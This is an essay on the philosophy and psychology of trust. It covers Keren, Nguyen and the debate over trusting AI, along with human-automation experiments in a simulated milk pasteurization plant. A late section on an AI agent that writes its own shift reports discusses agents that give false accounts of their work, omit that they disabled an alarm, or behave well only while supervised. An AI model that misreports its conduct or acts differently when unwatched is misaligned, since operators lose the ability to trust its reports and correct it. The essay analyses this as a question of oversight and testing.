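Keren also argues for preemptive reasons with two cases about diagnosis. Reina and Rebecca examine a patient separately and reach tentative diagnoses before they compare notes. If they agree, they keep the diagnosis, and otherwise they suspend judgement. Each knows that the other is relying on her, and there is nothing odd about this. Tim and Tom also have a patient to diagnose, but Tim believes on trust that the patient has a certain disease because Tom believes it, and Tom believes it on trust because Tim does. If either finds out the other's reason, he can no longer hold the belief on trust.

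Suppose a patient has one of two diseases, the doctors Reina and Rebecca are each right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 64 percent of cases and both are wrong in 4 percent. When they agree, they are right in 64 cases out of 68, or about 94 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for either doctor alone. Tim and Tom also agree, but their agreement adds no evidence for their diagnosis, because neither bases it on the patient.

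Keren argues that rival accounts can't explain this difference unless they include preemptive reasons. Tim and Tom can each believe the other is trustworthy, be optimistic about him and take the participant stance toward him, all at once. But if trusting someone's word means setting one's own evidence aside, then neither uses any evidence when both trust each other.

One could object that the circularity alone explains what goes wrong, since two doctors who merely relied on each other, without examining the patient, would be no better off. Tim might also still trust Tom if he took a quick look at the patient himself. Keren could answer that Tim would trust Tom less to the extent that he looked in order to check. This is plausible but assumes that checking and trust conflict, so the case won't persuade someone who doubts that.

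The same circularity could arise with a decision aid. Suppose the operator accepts the aid's diagnoses without looking at the sensor readings, the plant logs every accepted diagnosis as correct, and engineers use the log to update the aid. The operator and the aid might agree more and more often, but their agreement would not be evidence that either was right.

### When it makes sense to ignore evidence

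Setting evidence aside can still be sensible. Keren points out that a listener who trusts a speaker becomes less sensitive to his own evidence but more sensitive to hers. This may leave him better off if she is an expert or was better placed to see what happened. Raz, and later the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, argued that under certain conditions people make fewer mistakes if they let an authority's judgement replace their own than if they treat it as one more consideration.

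Suppose an alarm has two possible causes. The aid identifies the right one 90 percent of the time and the operator 70 percent of the time, with independent errors. On average, they will disagree on 34 of every 100 alarms, and the aid will be right on 27 of those. An operator who always follows the aid is right 90 percent of the time. If she overrules it in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, she is right only 80 percent of the time. Her own opinion helps only if she can tell when the aid is likely to be wrong, perhaps because she knows it is bad at diagnosing pumps.

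This calculation assumes that she knows how good the aid is. Keren holds that a belief based on trust is justified only if the belief that the source is trustworthy is also justified. That justification must ultimately depend, in his view, on beliefs that are not based on trust. If the operator trusts the aid because she trusts its manufacturer, she still needs evidence that is not based on trust, such as the manufacturer's record.

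Trust itself, however, can be rational without such evidence. Keren's example is a young man who trusts his first love to be faithful. He may have no good grounds for believing she will be, but his trust could still be rational if their love can't flourish without it. It's hard to think of a similar reason for trusting a diagnostic aid without evidence.

### How much checking trust can survive

A little checking is plausibly compatible with trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that monitoring may conflict with trust only past some threshold, and Keren treats trust as a matter of degree. But someone who secretly follows a driver all the way home to make sure he goes straight there clearly does not trust him to do so.

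Carter thinks Keren's claim about precautions may hold only for taking someone's word. In other cases, such as the insured car, he sees no conflict between trust and a precaution that only limits the damage. By the same reasoning, the shop owner could insure the money in the till and still trust her employee. The camera is different because it lets her catch him stealing and may deter him.

However, limiting the damage can sometimes undermine trust too. In an example from Chae's (2023) *Trust and Contingency Plans*, Bianca presents her fiancé, Ben, with an agreement that he will pay her $1 million if he is unfaithful and they divorce. Chae thinks Ben can reasonably be hurt even if Bianca only wants compensation, because she is treating her future as separate from his and still treats his faithfulness as an open question despite his promise. The problem is less clear for a couple who work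 out together how they would divide their property. Unlike with car insurance, Ben himself would have to pay. Carter's distinction may therefore need an exception for plans that shift the loss onto the trusted person.

Carter argues in *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust* that people can also check their own ability to trust well, much as a good basketball player keeps track of the distance from which she can reliably score. The shop owner could ask whether she is a good judge of character without investigating her employee. This seems right, but if she concludes that she is a poor judge, she will have a reason to doubt him as well.

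Monitoring may even help to restore trust. Gordon (2022), in *When Monitoring Facilitates Trust*, draws on research about couples therapy after an affair. Therapists often support a period in which the betrayed partner can check the other's phone, receipts and whereabouts, and they encourage the couple to reduce this checking over time. Gordon argues that the checking is important for rebuilding trust, and that the betrayed partner may already trust a little during it. Keren could accept most of this, since the checks provide evidence for the belief that trust requires, and trust can grow as the checking declines. *Monitoring and Institutional Trust Repair* (2026) makes a similar case for certain kinds of monitoring after institutions have abused their power. An operator who checks a new aid closely for several months is also collecting evidence that could later justify checking it less.

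### What trust adds to reliance

Keren has raised another difficulty for belief-based accounts, known as Trust's Meno problem. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks why knowledge is worth more than true opinion, given that a traveller with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get there just as well. Similarly, if the shop owner relies on her employee without trusting him, and the money is still there when she returns, what would she have gained by believing he was honest? Many people think trust has a distinct value that nothing else can replace, and it isn't obvious how a belief could provide it.

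*Trust's Meno problem* (2023) defends the belief-based account with Hawley's idea that trusting someone compliments them. The idea fits the account because a sincere compliment expresses a favourable belief. If the owner leaves the camera off only because it is broken, she has not complimented her employee, even though the money is just as safe. But the owner who switches the camera on also thinks well of him, so the compliment must involve more than the belief. This defence is more convincing when combined with Keren's account, on which an owner compliments her employee by treating his honesty as reason enough not to watch him.

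If trusting a diagnostic aid is valuable, the most obvious reason is that the operator saves time and attention by not checking its output. Leaving the output unchecked does not compliment the aid, so the value can't come from that.

*Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2026) builds an account of trust around this saving. On this account, trust is a property of reliance that comes in degrees, so anyone who relies on an AI system trusts it to some extent. Other things being equal, she trusts it more the less she monitors it. Her trust also rises with the gain she expects from relying on the system, which depends on how confident she is that it will perform well.

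Ferrario's example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to judge whether X-rays show COVID-19. Bob is as good as his colleagues at following the system when it is right and rejecting its predictions when it is wrong. But he keeps consulting the documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions, and has asked a data engineer to build him an interface for inspecting the system. He grants that the evidence supports its accuracy but says that "you can never be too sure." On Ferrario's account, Bob relies on the system as appropriately as his colleagues do, but with less trust. Similarly, the shop owner thought well of the one she relied on but took precautions anyway.

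Ferrario cites Keren for the opposition between trust and monitoring, but their accounts can conflict. Suppose an operator stops checking the aid because she is exhausted, while her confidence in it stays the same. On Ferrario's account, she now trusts it more because she is monitoring it less. Keren would say she doesn't, for the same reason that the nervous owner who forgot the camera did not trust her employee. Ferrario can still criticize the operator, because good reliance must also be calibrated, meaning it results from a correct assessment of what the system can do. Ferrario's account is practical for researchers because they can measure how much people monitor a system, though Ferrario acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the quantitative model systematically.

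### A rule that every output be checked

Suppose the operator's manager now requires her to check every diagnosis before acting on it. Bob's hospital also requires a series of checks. Ferrario argues that Bob's trust can still increase, because he can become more confident in the system while the amount of required monitoring stays the same.

Keren's account suggests that the operator could even trust the aid fully while making the required check. The check is her precaution only if she makes it to guard against an error by the aid. If she makes it just because the rule requires it, the manager is taking the precaution, and she is like an owner who films an employee for a training video. Keren also allows that someone can trust without having the chance to forgo precautions, as long as she would be willing to forgo them. A researcher who counts the required checks will therefore learn little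 about the operator's trust, and would learn more by counting any extra checks she makes or finding out what she would do without the rule.

But her trust may make the required checks less useful. An operator who trusts the aid sees a reason not to weigh the evidence again, even though the rule requires her to. She could comply by glancing at the sensor readings and agreeing with the aid, but then her agreement would be worth about as much as Tim's agreement with Tom.

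The operator would get the benefit that Reina and Rebecca get only if she made her own diagnosis before seeing the aid's. With the earlier figures of 90 percent for the aid and 70 percent for the operator, a diagnosis they both reached independently would be right about 95 percent of the time. They would disagree about roughly a third of alarms, and those would most need a closer look because the aid would be right about only 79 percent of them. But the operator would have to diagnose every alarm herself, so the aid would save her much less time.

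## The climbing rope and whether a machine can be trusted

A novice rock climber keeps putting a little weight on her rope to reassure herself that it will hold. An experienced climber doesn't think about her rope, so she can give the climb her full attention. Both rely on their ropes to catch them, but according to Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, only the experienced climber fully trusts hers.

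Nguyen holds that trusting something to do a job means having an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. A climber who trusts her rope tends to accept immediately that it will hold, and to deflect questions about whether she should accept this. Nguyen takes this two-part structure from Holton's work on willpower, in which a resolution combines an intention with a second intention not to let anything deflect the first. Trust and resolutions both save effort for creatures with limited attention, who must treat some matters as settled to think about others.

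The climber can have second thoughts and still trust the rope. A strong enough reason, such as a visible cut, can override her disposition not to question it. She stops trusting it only when any ordinary consideration is enough to make her question it. She can also ask general questions about reliability without losing her trust. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher who studies how fallible memory is, including her own, but still trusts her memory because she never doubts her recollection of what she had for breakfast. By the same standard, the operator could know the diagnostic aid's error rate and still trust it, as long as she accepted each diagnosis without question.

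Someone who distrusts a thing actively questions it, as people do when they test each step on ice. A hiker may walk a long way without questioning the ground, but if she has no tendency to resist such questions when the path gets rough, she neither trusts nor distrusts it.

### Whether the climber's trust is a belief

Nguyen was once in a head-on collision with a driver who had lost control of a car. Afterwards he relied on other drivers as much as before and would have rated their good will the same, but he could no longer drive without suspicion, and he concludes that he had lost his trust in them. Many beginning climbers also know that modern ropes don't break in normal use, but they don't trust the ropes and can't stop worrying. Arno Ilgner trains such climbers by having them jump off just above their last anchor until falling bores them.

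Keren could accept both cases, because, like his shop owner, they show only that someone can believe without trusting. The experienced climber presumably believes that her rope will hold, and a belief theorist could say that her tendency to accept this immediately is itself a belief. Nguyen's toddler is a harder case. He eats whatever Nguyen hands him, without reasons and, Nguyen thinks, without crediting Nguyen with any commitment or benevolence. This counts against theorists who say trust requires a belief about trustworthiness, which a toddler may be too young to have. It is less of a problem for those who require only a prediction, since a toddler can expect food to be good.

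Nguyen also separates what trust is from the grounds for it. So unlike Keren, he would say that an operator trusts the aid even if she has stopped questioning it only because she is tired. He can still criticize her, because he thinks people can be gullible about technology as well as about what others tell them. They are gullible when they build a new device into their thinking without considering how it could mislead them or how its makers might later change it.

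### Betrayal by things

Most philosophers would say that the climber merely relies on her rope, because a rope that snaps can disappoint her but can't betray her. Nguyen agrees that the possibility of betrayal separates trust from reliance, but argues that objects can betray us too. After earthquakes, people write about feeling betrayed by the ground. They still rely on it as much as before, so they must have lost something other than reliance.

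To explain how this feeling could be appropriate, Nguyen starts with failing memory. A person's memory has made her no promises and bears her no good will, but she has been using it as part of herself, so it makes sense for her to feel betrayed when it fails. Nguyen thinks people integrate external things into themselves in much the same way once they stop questioning them. Drivers do this with a car's steering, so its failure feels like a betrayal, whereas a collapsing bookshelf is only annoying. Commitments seem to matter less. Someone let down by a payroll clerk may be furious, but Nguyen doubts that she would feel betrayed.

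This plausibly explains the feeling, but it doesn't follow that the rope has wronged anybody. Nguyen agrees, and says he isn't trying to show that objects deserve moral criticism. Sanford Goldberg, whom he discusses, suggests that people who feel let down by a device are really holding its designers to account. But nobody designed the ground, and a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope mostly needs to know how worn it is, whatever the manufacturer intended. Similarly, an aid may have become unreliable because its sensors have drifted since the plant installed it.

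### Why many philosophers reserve trust for agents

For Jones, trust requires something that can respond to our dependence on it, while Hawley requires something that can make a commitment. A rope can do neither, so on either view a climber can only rely on it, not trust it. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) uses a belay rope as an example of mere reliance. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) analyses trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as good will or commitment. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether a machine could ever have that factor.

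As Inkeri Koskinen uses the word, trust is possible only between agents who can take responsibility for their actions, so scientists can rely on AI but cannot trust it. When nobody can follow how a system works, she calls that reliance blind. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that people are opaque in similar ways, and that people can still take responsibility for what an opaque system does. Koskinen's best answer is probably that someone can ask a scientist to explain a classification and hold the scientist to that explanation.

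Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI*, names Mark Ryan among those who argue against extending the language of trust to things that aren't agents. Much of this disagreement is about words, since everyone can agree that the experienced climber relies on her rope, believes it will hold and has stopped thinking about it. The definitions do classify some cases differently. Under Nguyen's definition, Kant's neighbours trusted him if they stopped checking whether he would pass, whatever they thought of his good will. But Viehoff argues that it wouldn't matter which definition people used if they all shared and understood it.

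In practice they don't, and Viehoff points out that a definition restricted to agents also limits what people can *distrust*. Under that definition, an operator who said she distrusted the aid would be speaking loosely at best. A defender of the definition could answer that she should just call it unreliable. That works for an aid that is often wrong, but less well for one that its makers have oversold or designed to serve somebody else's interests.

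### What the operator has to believe about the aid

To rely on the aid sensibly, the operator needs to believe that it is usually right about alarms like the one she is facing. Some accounts require her to believe more, but they don't require the aid to have good will.

According to Nejati-Mehr and colleagues, Simion and Kelp (2023) define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and derive an artefact's obligations from its functions. These include what its designers made it to do and its "etiological" functions, meaning whatever it did in the past that explains why it is still around. On this account, the operator would have to believe that the aid has the function of identifying the causes of alarms and is disposed to fulfil it. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool can have obligations at all.

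Whoever is right about obligations, the operator should find out what the aid is for. An aid designed to prevent unnecessary shutdowns might report a minor cause whenever the evidence is mixed. It may fulfil this function perfectly and still be a bad guide for an operator trying to prevent an explosion. This is also a problem for Simion and Kelp, because it suggests that fulfilling a function makes a system trustworthy only to people whose interests the function serves. They could reply that the aid also has a duty to protect the plant, but they would have to show which function this duty comes from.

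*Trusting as a Moral Act* (2025), a doctoral thesis from Tübingen, defends a belief-based account on which people can trust AI systems. On this account, trusting involves a normative stance rooted in the belief that the trusted party will act in a trustworthy way. A system's trustworthiness depends partly on its technical capacities and partly on how the people behind it describe them. If the vendor says the aid is good with valve faults but bad with pump faults, the operator can trust it with valves. The same software is less trustworthy if the vendor advertises it for every kind of fault.

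Durán and Pozzi give a human example of misrepresentation. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. They think her patients very likely trusted her because the patients didn't know she was unqualified.

Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, describes clinicians as giving an AI system discretionary authority over medical questions. Viehoff explains that, on this account, clinicians expect the system to serve its purpose but blame its designers if it doesn't. People who think only agents can be trusted could accept nearly all of this and say that the operator trusts the vendor and relies on the aid. Nickel himself sketches a way of reducing trust in AI to other relationships. Whichever description is right, the operator should not only check the aid's accuracy but also compare the vendor's claims with the plant's own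 records and find out who will be held responsible for any false claims.

### A good record without an explanation

Many AI systems are opaque, meaning that even their developers can't follow how they arrive at a particular output. Baron (2025) argues in *Trust, Explainability and AI* that people don't need explanations to trust such systems in the ways appropriate for AI. On ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), he imagines someone finding an alien device that turns out to be very good at suggesting recipes. Nobody could explain the device even in principle, but after enough good recipes it seems fine to rely on it. Doctors can likewise measure a diagnostic system's accuracy without looking inside it, by comparing its diagnoses with the diseases patients actually have.

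Baron thinks this kind of evidence can also justify Nguyen's unquestioning attitude. Trusting a person to act out of good will requires some understanding of why she acts. But Baron thinks it would be a mistake to trust current AI systems in that way, because they don't have the sort of minds that could have good will toward anyone.

Ning Fan replied that an AI system must be explainable to be trustworthy. According to Robertson (2025) in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Baron thinks we can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if we have a sound inductive basis, but Fan thinks its opacity rules this out. Robertson considers Baron's case stronger than Fan does.

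A sound inductive basis may be harder to get than it seems, though. Suppose the aid has diagnosed 200 alarms and got every one right. An aid that was wrong 1.5 percent of the time would have only about a 5 percent chance of doing this, so the record is good evidence that the true error rate is lower, at least for the same mix of alarms. But suppose only five of the 200 alarms came from failed pumps. An aid that got 45 percent of pump failures wrong would also have about a 5 percent chance of getting all five right, so the perfect record is little evidence of how well the aid diagnoses pump failures.

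An explanation could help here. If the operator learned that the aid uses only the temperature curve, and that stuck valves and failed pumps produce the same curve, she would know not to rely on the aid to tell the two faults apart. I think this is the best argument for Fan's side, but Baron could answer that testing the aid on simulated pump failures would reveal the same weakness.

Explanations can also mislead. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, notes that systems designed to explain themselves can be as opaque as those that aren't, and that an explanation is useful only to someone who trusts it. Explanations therefore don't seem strictly necessary, but the operator needs a way to find out which alarms the record covers.

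Durán has defended trust in opaque medical systems using a view called computational reliabilism. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* lists its four criteria: verification and validation methods, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. A track record meets only the third. The operator can't run most of the tests herself, but she can ask whether the vendor ran them and whether they covered pumps.

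Wood recommends learning about a system by working with it. He compares people who use opaque military systems to dog handlers, who can't see inside a dog's mind but come to sense when it is likely to misbehave. He wants these users to help train their systems and to try to trick or break them, which would expose failures that an ordinary record might not contain. Wood admits that familiarity doesn't always make pet owners good at predicting their animals, so an operator should also check her hunches against what happens.

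Coliva (2026), in *Hinges and AI*, thinks that current discussions of AI are really about its trustworthiness, and that the attitude of trust needs a separate account. She proposes "hinge trust", which has no moral connotations and underlies all inquiry. The metaphor comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that the hinges must stay put if a door is to turn. An operator who checks the aid against a pressure gauge takes the gauge for granted, and could check the gauge only by taking something else for granted. Coliva's distinction allows an operator to trust the aid in this way before she has evidence that it is trustworthy. But the operator has other ways to diagnose an alarm, so she has little need to treat the aid as a hinge.

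### When the system reports on its own work

Suppose the company replaces the aid with an AI agent that opens the bypass itself, orders the repair and writes the shift report. Nguyen's idea of trust as making something part of oneself fits this agent less well than it fits a rope. Wood rejects a similar idea, the "centaur" model of a soldier fused with a machine, because an autonomous system can do things its user never intended. He wants handlers to view such systems as teammates, even though he doesn't think they are agents yet. Viewing them this way has its own dangers, and Wood cites a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

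Wood draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman to distinguish trust in someone's performance from moral trust, which includes trust in their sincerity. He thinks tests could show that an opaque system is capable and reliable, and perhaps even ethical, if it always holds back when civilians are at risk. But he finds it unclear how an AI system could be sincere.

The operator didn't much need the aid to be sincere, because she could send a colleague to look at the valve. But her evidence of the agent's past successes may consist of its own reports. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its AI agents had given a false account of its conduct. If the plant's agent did this, it could log 200 successes in 200 alarms even if it had succeeded far less often, and the log would no longer support Baron's inductive argument. Believing the agent is competent wouldn't solve the problem,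 since a more competent agent could also write a more convincing false report.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues define an act as honest toward someone insofar as it gives her objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate with her in what they are doing together. Avoiding falsehoods is not enough for honesty. In one of their examples, persecutors looking for Saint Athanasius meet him rowing on a river and ask where he is. "Not far away," he replies, and rows on. Similarly, a shift report could correctly state that the temperature had returned to normal but omit that the agent had switched off an alarm.

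Honesty also depends on what is at stake for the listener. In another of their examples, Norma believes from a weather report that it won't rain. She can act on this belief herself, but she shouldn't flatly assert it to Bob, who is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain. By this standard, an agent that is fairly sure of a diagnosis should tell the operator about its remaining doubt if a mistake could be disastrous.

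Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think that honesty applies only to systems that can aptly be treated as persons, and they take no position on whether any AI system could be one. They contrast Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which discusses Claude much as if it were a person, with Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI", which he wants to have no agency. They argue that Bengio can't base his case for safety on both honesty and a lack of agency, and should focus on reliability instead. The operator doesn't have to settle this, because she can detect a misleading report by comparing it with instruments that the agent can't alter, whether she calls the report dishonest or unreliable.

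She should also find out what role the agent has. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that the social roles of AI systems are so poorly defined that it is unclear which norms of honesty apply to them. If the plant's agent works as the operator's assistant, she can expect it to volunteer whatever she needs to know. If it works for the company's auditors, it may have instructions to withhold some things from her.

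Motives matter most when an agent could behave well for a bad reason. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues describe Melanie, who is helpful and cooperative toward a man because she plans to steal all his money later. Her good conduct so far is poor evidence of what she will do once he trusts her. A faulty gauge, by contrast, is just as faulty when nobody is checking it. If an AI agent pursues goals of its own, its record under supervision may also be poor evidence of what it does without supervision.

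Someone who thinks competence is enough could reply that this is still a question of reliability, namely how reliably the agent behaves when nobody is watching. That is a good reply, and it avoids crediting the agent with good will. But to choose the right tests, testers have to consider what the agent might be aiming at and when it would gain from misleading people. The operator can compare the agent's reports with the valve positions that a separate instrument records, but the developers would have to test whether the reports stay accurate when the agent has reason to think nobody will check them.

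## The simulated pasteurization plant and operators' belief in a machine's competence

Engineers became interested in trust because operators of automated plants can often choose whether to do a task by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Ideally an operator would choose whichever works better, but she can only act on her own view of which that is. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, note that evaluating a system's performance is itself a skill. In one experiment with a simulated milk plant, three people always ran a pump by hand and three others always left it on automatic. All six had the same pump, so its reliability can't explain the difference.

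According to *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), the earliest research on trust in automation proposed that trust affects when a supervisor intervenes. Testing this required a theory of trust in machines, which the human-factors researcher Bonnie Muir built from research on trust between people.

### Muir's theory

Muir combined two existing accounts of trust, which Jieun Lee (2020) describes in detail in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. The first came from the sociologist Bernard Barber, who studied trust in institutions and professions. Barber held that people who trust expect the natural and moral order to persist, others to perform their roles competently, and those with a duty to put other people's interests first to do so. A patient, for example, expects her surgeon to operate well and not to recommend an operation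 she doesn't need.

The second account, by John Rempel and colleagues, describes how trust grows between partners in a close relationship. At first a woman trusts her partner because his behaviour has been consistent (*predictability*). Later she trusts him because of the kind of person she thinks he is (*dependability*). Finally she has *faith* that he will go on caring for her in situations unlike any they have faced.

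Muir crossed the two accounts to make a grid. The grid pairs competence with three expectations an operator can have of a machine: that it will behave predictably (predictability), that it has a dependable nature (dependability), and that it will stay dependable (faith). Muir thought trust in an unfamiliar machine would grow in the same order as trust in a partner, from predictability to dependability to faith.

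Every entry in the grid is an expectation, so the theory fits the belief-based account well, at least if trust requires only a positive expectation and not outright belief. Faith fits too, although Rempel and colleagues describe it as going "beyond the available evidence", because for Muir faith in a machine is the expectation that it will cope with situations it hasn't yet faced. An operator who has only seen her diagnostic aid handle valves but expects it to handle pumps too has faith in this sense, and her faith is a belief, though perhaps a poorly supported one.

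### A pump that makes mistakes

Muir and Neville Moray tested the theory in two experiments, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996). Participants ran a simulated milk pasteurization plant and tried to pasteurize as much milk as possible. Jieun Lee, who later rebuilt the simulation in new software, describes how it worked. A pump moved raw milk from a vat to a heater. If the milk left the heater at 70 to 85 degrees Celsius, a valve sent it on as finished product. Hotter milk was burnt and went to waste, while cooler milk went back to the vat. The operators always controlled the heating by hand, but could either type in a pump rate or let the pump set its own rate to match the incoming milk.

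The experimenters made the pump err in two ways. It could pump at a different rate from the one the operator or controller requested, and its display could show a different rate from the real one. Each error could be constant, variable, or absent, which gave nine versions of the plant. In Lee's reconstruction, a constant error made the rate 10 percent too high, and a variable error made it change at random around the correct value.

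Operators rated the pump by marking a line that ran from "not at all" to "extremely high". They rated how much they trusted it overall, and also its competence (how well it performed its function and produced the requested flow), its predictability, its dependability and their faith in it. The researchers measured use separately, by the share of time operators left the pump on automatic and how often they adjusted it by hand.

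Muir and Moray found that trust depended mainly on how competent operators thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced it significantly, even one that did not affect the plant's overall performance. For example, if a pump always delivers 10 percent too much, an operator who wants 44 litres a second can ask for 40. The error is then harmless, but it is still evidence that the pump is inaccurate, so it should reduce her trust if trust is a belief about the pump's competence rather than only satisfaction with the output.

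When operators distrusted one function of a component, they also came to trust another function of the same component less, but their trust in independent components and other systems did not fall. This pattern makes sense if trust is a belief, because two functions of one pump may well share a cause of failure, such as a worn part, while a faulty pump is little evidence about a separate valve.

Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the job by hand when they distrusted it. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it, which fits Keren's account of trust. But belief, trust and a lack of checking went together in the plant, so the experiments can't show whether an operator could believe the pump was competent and still distrust it, like the shop owner with the camera.

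Early on, an operator's faith in the pump was the best predictor of how much she trusted it. Dependability became the best predictor later, and predictability last, the reverse of the order Muir had expected. New operators have hardly seen the pump do anything, so they can only judge it by their general assumptions about how such machines will perform. The early role of faith therefore need not mean that people begin with a leap of faith and look for evidence afterwards. A belief theorist can say that these assumptions are beliefs too, and that operators replaced them with better-informed ones as they gained experience.

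### How trust changes after a fault

Moray and John Lee used a similar plant to follow trust from one trial to the next. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the design. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, each with an automatic mode, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each of 60 trials over three days. A pump failed to respond accurately on trial 26 for that trial only, and faults began again on trial 40 and continued. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply when it failed.

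Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings, which Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce with its coefficients. With two of the products multiplied out, it is:

trust(t) = 0.570 × trust(t−1) − 0.740 × fault(t) + 0.296 × fault(t−1) + 0.062 × performance(t) − 0.013 × performance(t−1)

Here *t* is the current trial and *t*−1 the one before. Trust runs from 1 to 10, and performance is a percentage of the best possible. The fault variable is 0 if the pump works properly and otherwise runs from 1 (an average error of 15 percent) to 4 (35 percent).

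If performance stays at 80 percent and there are no faults, trust settles at about 9.1. If the largest fault then occurs on one trial, trust drops to about 6.2, even if the operator keeps performance at 80 percent. It recovers to 8.6 on the next trial if there is no fault, and returns to its old level over the following few trials. If the fault continues instead, trust falls to 5.7 on the second trial and gradually approaches 5. The separate term for faults means that operators lost trust even when the output didn't suffer, as they did in Muir and Moray's experiments.

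Jieun Lee reports that in Lee and Moray's experiment trust was lowest when the fault first appeared and could then partly recover while the fault continued. Under the equation, trust can recover during a fault only if performance improves. A plausible explanation is that operators learned how the pump went wrong and worked around it. This would have given them good reason to expect better results from the plant as a whole, but not to think the pump itself was any better.

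The instructions make this distinction hard to draw. Dekarske and colleagues point out that Lee and Moray told participants they would assess "the plant's performance" on four criteria, including their trust in the system. They suspect this encouraged participants to adjust their trust ratings to match the plant's performance. The equation may therefore partly describe how people grade a plant's performance.

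### Trust compared with self-confidence

An operator who trusts a controller may still prefer to do the job herself if she thinks she is better at it. John Lee examined this in his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), which reports four experiments with the pasteurization plant. Participants rated both their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Raeth and Reising give the resulting equation for use:

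use(t) = φ × use(t−1) + A₁ × [trust(t) − self-confidence(t)] + A₂ × individual bias + A₃ × a(t)

*Use* is how much of the work the operator gives the automation, φ is how strongly it depends on her previous use, and *a* stands for random events. The three *A*s are weights. The individual bias is how readily a particular operator accepts automation in general.

Suppose one operator rates her trust in a controller at 8 out of 10 and her own ability at 9, while another rates them at 4 and 2. Other things being equal, the second operator will use the controller more, even though she trusts it only half as much. Inferring their trust from their use would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

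A belief theorist can accept this part of the model by treating self-confidence as a belief about one's own competence. Operators then choose between automatic and manual control by comparing two beliefs. But the equation also includes past use and individual bias, and neither is a belief about how good the controller is. In his third experiment, John Lee found that the biases corresponded to people's general attitudes toward automation. Two operators with the same opinion of a controller and of themselves could therefore use it differently.

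Lee's model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in the use of the three automatic controllers. These figures are high, but they don't measure how much trust contributed, because an operator who leaves a pump on automatic for twenty trials in a row is easy to predict from her previous choice alone.

The fourth experiment tested what information operators used to control the plant. Operators monitored the automation more often when they didn't trust it, which agrees with Muir and Moray's result. Distrustful operators therefore gathered more evidence about the automation, so they were probably in a better position than trusting ones to notice if their opinion of it was wrong.

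### Dependability instead of faith

No one directly challenged Muir and Moray's finding about faith for more than twenty years. Jieun Lee then repeated the experiment with twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba, more participants than the original had. Each student trained for at least eight sessions, and one needed seventeen, before moving on to four runs on each of the nine versions of the plant. Three students let the main vat run empty, which crashed the plant, so Lee analysed only the other nine students' ratings. She had calculated that she needed ten students to have a good chance of detecting the link between faith and early trust.

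Dependability was the best predictor of trust at every stage. The table shows the percentage of the variation in trust ratings that each of the three ratings accounted for on its own.

| When the students gave the ratings | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first using the automatic pump | 42 | 90 | 45 |
| After the first training session | 83 | 92 | 69 |
| After the last training session | 42 | 86 | 26 |
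| After the version without errors | 69 | 90 | 52 |

Lee and her colleagues published the study in 2021. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a failure to replicate the original and calls for further attempts. In her thesis, Jieun Lee also reports a partial replication with engineering students, this time both men and women. Dependability again predicted trust best at the start and at most later points. Faith was the best predictor when participants felt they understood how all the plant's subsystems worked. If that result holds up, it fits Muir's definition of faith better than the idea of a leap, since people who understand a machine have better grounds for predicting how it will cope with new situations.

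I think the figures for dependability are less informative than they look. The dependability question asked how far the operator could "count on the pump to do its job", and the trust question asked how far she trusted the pump. Most people would hear these as nearly the same question. If trust develops from dependability, people must count on a machine before they come to trust it, and ratings this similar can't show that order. But the replications count against the claim that trust begins in faith, because the early faith ratings accounted for only about half as much of the variation as dependability did.

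Competence also predicted trust less well than in the original. In eight of the nine versions, the best predictor was now the machine's "responsibility". In Barber's theory, responsibility concerns duties to other people, but here the students rated how far the pump performed the task it was designed to do and kept up the volume of milk in the system. This, like competence, concerns how well the pump worked, and the two sets of ratings were closely correlated. The students were in effect answering two versions of a question about competence, so their answers don't support the reading that they credited the pump with something like good will.

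Not every sign of incompetence reduced trust this time. When the display was accurate, the students gave a pump that delivered random amounts an average trust rating of 84.9 out of 100, compared with 83.8 for a pump that worked perfectly. Errors in the display did reduce trust, which averaged 83.0 when the display was accurate and 74.9 when it varied at random. The students may have trusted the random pump as much as the perfect one because they didn't notice its errors. The random variation in the pump was small, typically about 2 percent, and even students who knew that something was wrong couldn't tell the control errors from the display errors.

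The greatest change was that the students left the pump on automatic 64 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent in the original experiment. Lee suggests this was because automation had become much more familiar by 2018, when she ran the study, and because the students found manual control difficult and lacked confidence in it. The second explanation is what John Lee's equation would predict. She adds that cultural differences and missing details about the original plant could explain some of the discrepancies.

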